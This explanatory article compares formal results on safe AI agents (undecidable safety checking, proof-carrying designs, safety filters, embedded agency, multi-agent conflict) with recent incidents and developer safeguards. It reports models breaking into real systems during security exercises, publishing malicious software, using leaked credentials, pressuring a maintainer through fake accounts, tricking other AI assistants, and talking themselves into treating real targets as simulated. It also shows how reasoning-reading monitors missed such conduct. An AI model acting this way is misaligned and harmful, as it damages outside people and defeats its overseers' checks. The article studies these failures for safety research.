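- The system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person can prove the answer to a problem, the system has a nonzero chance of solving it.

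No system can be accurate, be trusted to be accurate, and solve every problem that people can solve. Suppose a system A always finishes, and a program P runs A on P's own code to check whether P always stops. If A's answer is that P always stops, P loops forever. Otherwise, P stops at once. An accurate A can't answer that P always stops, because P would then loop forever. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can therefore prove that P stops, but A can't give that answer.

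The same argument works if the program enters a harmful state instead of looping, as long as A never enters such a state itself. An accurate and trusted safety checker therefore can't approve some programs that its users can prove safe. Retraining A to recognize the program doesn't help, because someone can write a new program based on the retrained version.

This is a mild limitation for safety. A checker that answers "don't know" about a safe program makes the robot less useful but doesn't let anything dangerous through. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a system can fail it on a single contrived program. People fail similar tests. If Ann never gives a wrong answer, she can't answer "Will Ann answer no to this question?", though her friends can work out that she won't answer no. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that people reason better than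 AI. They also say that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### Building an agent together with its proof

The computability results apply to methods that have to work for all programs, so they don't stop anyone from writing one program and proving it safe. Alfonseca and colleagues thought restricted classes of programs would be useless for containing a superintelligence, because it would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as input. But many programs in general-purpose languages are easy to check, including any program that has no valve instruction and can't create or run other code.

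In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every system to be guaranteed to finish within a limited number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can settle a question for all finite systems, even if a checker can settle it for one. That is true, but engineers building one robot only need a proof that covers that robot and whatever it can turn into.

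Checking safety in advance is harder for a learned system because nobody writes its policy by hand. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network until it performs well, but this doesn't produce a proof about what the network will do. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes running, so a checker could in principle try every possible input. But even a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues mention a shortcut that divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply and checks each region. They also suggest filtering the network's outputs for safety, so that the proof doesn't have to cover the learned policy.

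An agent that runs its network over and over may never finish, even if each run finishes. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that this makes safety checkable in principle but doesn't make the agent safe. Like any fallback, the final state has to be safe to enter from wherever the agent is.

Engineers who want a proof about the learned policy itself need a new one after every update, unless the original proof covers the learning rule. Moser and colleagues discuss the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. They show that any system that accepts only proven improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. A robot that learned this way might reject most of what ordinary training would teach it.

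The proof also needs an exact definition of what the robot must not do. The gas valve is an easy case because the robot can open it only with a particular command, whereas many different actions could start a fire. For AI agents that send emails, Ray (2026) notes in *What Can Be Enforced?* that only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information.

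## Do the theories fit present-day AI agents?

An agent built on a language model writes messages, runs programs and uses websites, often for hours without supervision. Most theorems about safe learning concern simpler agents. They assume, in various combinations, that designers can state the dangers, that an agent will be cautious once it detects one, that it will cooperate with its supervisors, and that we can study it in isolation and from the outside.

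### Filters for conversations

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) argues that a chatbot's sentence is an action, like pressing a car's accelerator, because it can lead to an accident several steps later. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot says to put it in a bowl and microwave it. The advice is harmless unless the child picks a metal bowl. The paper proposes a safety filter that checks where each sentence might lead and changes it as little as possible. In this case, the filter would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

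In their model, the state consists of the state of the world, the AI's internal state (such as its encoding of the conversation so far), and the person's beliefs and intentions, which the AI can't observe. The reward represents what people value, and a constraint requires the AI to keep their critical needs satisfied at all times, for any conceivable human behaviour.

It is hard to decide what counts as conceivable. If it includes everything physically possible, no sentence is safe, because a child can ignore the advice and use a metal bowl anyway. Suppose that 2 percent of children would use a metal bowl after the first sentence and 0.1 percent after the corrected one. A filter that requires a probability of zero would block both sentences. A filter with a limit of 0.5 percent would allow only the corrected one, but it needs reliable estimates of what children do. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that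 generative models trained on vast records of human behaviour can provide these estimates. They acknowledge that listing all the constraints by hand is difficult. Refusing to answer isn't a reliable fallback, because a hungry child may go ahead without advice.

Companies already use looser versions of this idea for agents. OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a session for signs that it is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session, and the user then decides whether the agent may continue. When OpenAI replayed tasks in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. But the monitor reacts to signs of trouble, and nobody has proved that it will always pause the session in time.

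In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports how several monitors would have handled three incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems. Its live monitors, which can block actions, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, and classifiers for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account lacks an advantage of a car's safety filter, which works with any driver because it doesn't depend on the driver's explanations.

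### Recognizing danger and carrying on

In the theorems, an agent automatically becomes cautious when it detects danger. For example, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm requires the agent to ask its mentor when it finds no similar precedent. A language model has no such rule. The same network produces both its statements about danger and its next action, and the action may not match the statements.

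Anthropic's incidents happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. The model then used leaked credentials to get into one company's live database.

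The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic tested whether it could have recognized that they were real by showing the evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs that the systems were real in only 1 percent of its actions.

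The researchers then restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent, the same share as before. Telling the model outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

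Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when a reminder of the limits of the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. The theorems about mentors include no such effect, because in them the agent's rule for asking applies however active the agent has recently been.

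Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to evidence. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered the company. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked significantly less often.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a separate incident during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

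Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

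Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The models also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, a conclusion that would have required the models to stop.

This kind of biased reasoning could defeat a pessimistic rule too. At one point in Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent, or less. Suppose a pessimistic agent has to plan for the worst among models that together cover more than 98 percent of its belief. It would have to consider the possibility that the target is real if it put the chance at 5 percent, but could ignore that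 possibility at 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter's agent can't adjust its beliefs in this way, because it updates them only by Bayes' rule.

Newer models may do better. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while none of the other six did so in more than 8 percent. The rate was 1 percent or less for the three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5. But these three were much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2 percent of runs, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

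All this evidence comes from security exercises with the usual safeguards turned off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the experiments show that an agent can describe a danger correctly and carry on anyway. For agents like these, a better detector won't be enough unless something outside the model forces the model to switch to a fallback, or someone can prove that training has made the model switch by itself.

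### Will the agent ask for help?

An agent with aims of its own might also avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty for strategic reasons, but proposes asking for help as part of training, not as a way to catch such agents after release. During training, designers can make the agent uncertain about its own objective. The agent then has a reason to ask, because it can learn from the answer what it is supposed to achieve.

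Suppose the kitchen robot finds an old vase beside the bin and is 60 percent sure that its owner wants to keep it. Doing what the owner wants is worth 10 points, doing the opposite costs 10, and asking costs 1. If the robot acts on its best guess, it can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.

If it asks first, it gets 9, so it asks.

The incentive to ask disappears if the robot is too confident. At 99 percent, acting without asking is worth 9.8 points, so it doesn't ask, even if it is wrong. With these numbers, it asks only when it is less than 95 percent sure. The incentive also disappears if training has given the robot a fixed goal that has nothing to do with what the owner wants, because asking then loses it a point and gains it nothing.

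Designers can't easily confirm that they have produced the right kind of uncertainty. Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised work as a form of distribution shift, and a deceptive agent is one that stops behaving well after the shift. But designers can observe an agent only while supervising it in some way. Anthropic found a small sign of this problem in Mythos 5. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27 percent when the researchers called the answer a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Even so, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal actions in any of its incidents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

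A cooperative agent also needs a way to stop. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Earlier experiments had shown that giving agents a simple way to quit can help considerably.

### An agent inside the world it models

In a standard MDP, an agent's actions can't change the rule it uses to choose them. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare this to playing a video game, where the player can lose but nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so its actions can change its own program, and its model of the world has to fit inside the world.

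The agent's list of hypotheses won't include the real world. If the agent rewrites itself or builds a successor, it has to make sure the result still pursues the right goals. Processes inside the agent might also develop different goals.

Even simple choices become harder to reason about. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and decides by proving theorems about its own program. If the agent will take the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. An agent that found a proof of that statement could take the five because of it, and its choice would make the statement true.

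Language-model agents are embedded in more ordinary ways. An agent writes part of its own memory, including the summaries that Järviniemi and colleagues edited. Anthropic paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88 percent soon after the model chose its plan and later fell almost to zero. It then jumped to about 40 percent just after the model replaced its memory with a new summary. A theorem that describes the agent by a fixed policy and a growing history of observations leaves out this kind of change.

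Designers can bring part of the problem back within the ordinary theory by treating the agent's own files as part of the state and adding "the safety filter is off" to the failure set. The theorem about filters then applies, as long as the model covers every way the agent could switch the filter off. There may be few such ways for a kitchen robot whose filter runs on a separate chip, but a great many for an agent that manages the computers it runs on.

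### Safe alone, unsafe together

Plaut's agenda sets aside harm that arises when agents that are each safe on their own interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) groups such failures into three kinds. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate in ways people don't want, as when pricing programs together keep prices high.

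Two cars with perfect filters can crash because they fail to coordinate. Suppose they approach each other in a single lane at 20 m/s, and each can brake at 5 m/s². Each filter treats whatever is ahead as stationary, so it starts braking when the gap is 40 m, the distance its own car needs to stop. This would prevent a crash with a parked car, but here both cars are moving, so each has only 20 m before they meet. They collide at about 14 m/s each.

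A gap of 80 m is enough if both cars are certain to brake in time. But if one car has to allow for anything the other might do, no gap is enough, because the other car can still run into it after it has stopped. A useful guarantee for one agent therefore depends on assumptions about other agents, which may themselves be learning and changing. The same problem arises when agents are in conflict. During the UK incident, Mythos 5 also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into unintended actions. An assistant that is safe when it reads honest text might not be safe when another agent writes text to mislead it.

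### Advice that an attacker can read

Whether advice is safe can depend on who reads it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked which tactics to expect, it listed them, so a bully could get the list by making the same claim.

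Mattsson and colleagues model this as a game between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains, the other loses. An AI gives advice. In October 2026 they proved that three conditions can't all hold:

- In every game of a certain broad class, the advice lets the defender work out their best strategy.
- In at least one of these games, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out theirs.
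- Both sides can read the advice and everything they need to interpret it.

This is because a good defence reveals the best attack. Suppose a guard can watch either a safe containing $2,000 or a till containing $1,000, and a burglar can rob only one. The guard's best strategy is to watch the safe two thirds of the time, chosen at random, because the burglar then expects about $667 from either target. The burglar's best strategy is to make both of the guard's choices equally good. If the burglar goes for the safe with probability q, the guard loses an average of $2,000q by watching the till and $1,000(1 − q) by watching the safe, and these are equal when q is one third.

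Anyone can solve a game this small without help. In a game with thousands of options, finding either side's best strategy may be too hard for both players. But once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, finding its own best strategy in response only requires solving a set of linear equations, which is believed to be an easier problem. The proof assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and do any calculation the defender can.

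A guard who follows the advice loses at most about $667 on average, even if the burglar has read it too. If the advice is published, the guard gives up only the chance that an uninformed burglar would have chosen badly.

Publishing facts about the world can be worse than publishing strategies. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the defender and another player search for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places, and split it if they both choose the right one. Without advice, each gets half on average. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If both learn, each gets half again, so public advice doesn't help the defender.

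Mattsson and colleagues prove that in some games, revealing part of the truth helps only one side. For instance, announcing which of the guard's two radios works would help the guard but not the burglar, while announcing which door is unlocked would help both. An AI could also avoid the tradeoff if it could tell who was asking. Otherwise, a filter that judges a sentence only by its content will either be less helpful or give attackers some help.

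### What developers do instead

Developers mostly rely on several imperfect safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides them into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the company adds large-scale protection against misuse and misalignment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

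Containment restricts the environment, so engineers don't have to understand the model's policy, and they can test whether a connection exists. But it depends on people setting it up correctly. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Containment also becomes less useful after release, because customers want agents that can act on the outside world.

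Halting is a fallback, and during research it is usually a safe one, since nobody depends on the model's next sentence. Thirty-five seconds also seems fast enough for agents like those in the incidents. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions, and Anthropic's incident runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so the model took an action every 19 to 65 seconds on average. At that rate, it would have taken about two more actions at most after an order to stop.

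But somebody has to notice the problem first. The Mythos 5 run ended only because it ran out of time. Anthropic later discovered what had happened by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. That search missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also argues that developers should have to document why they believe a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something similar, but with a proof instead of an argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous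 as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A training run also keeps changing the model, so evidence from the start of the run may no longer apply by the end.
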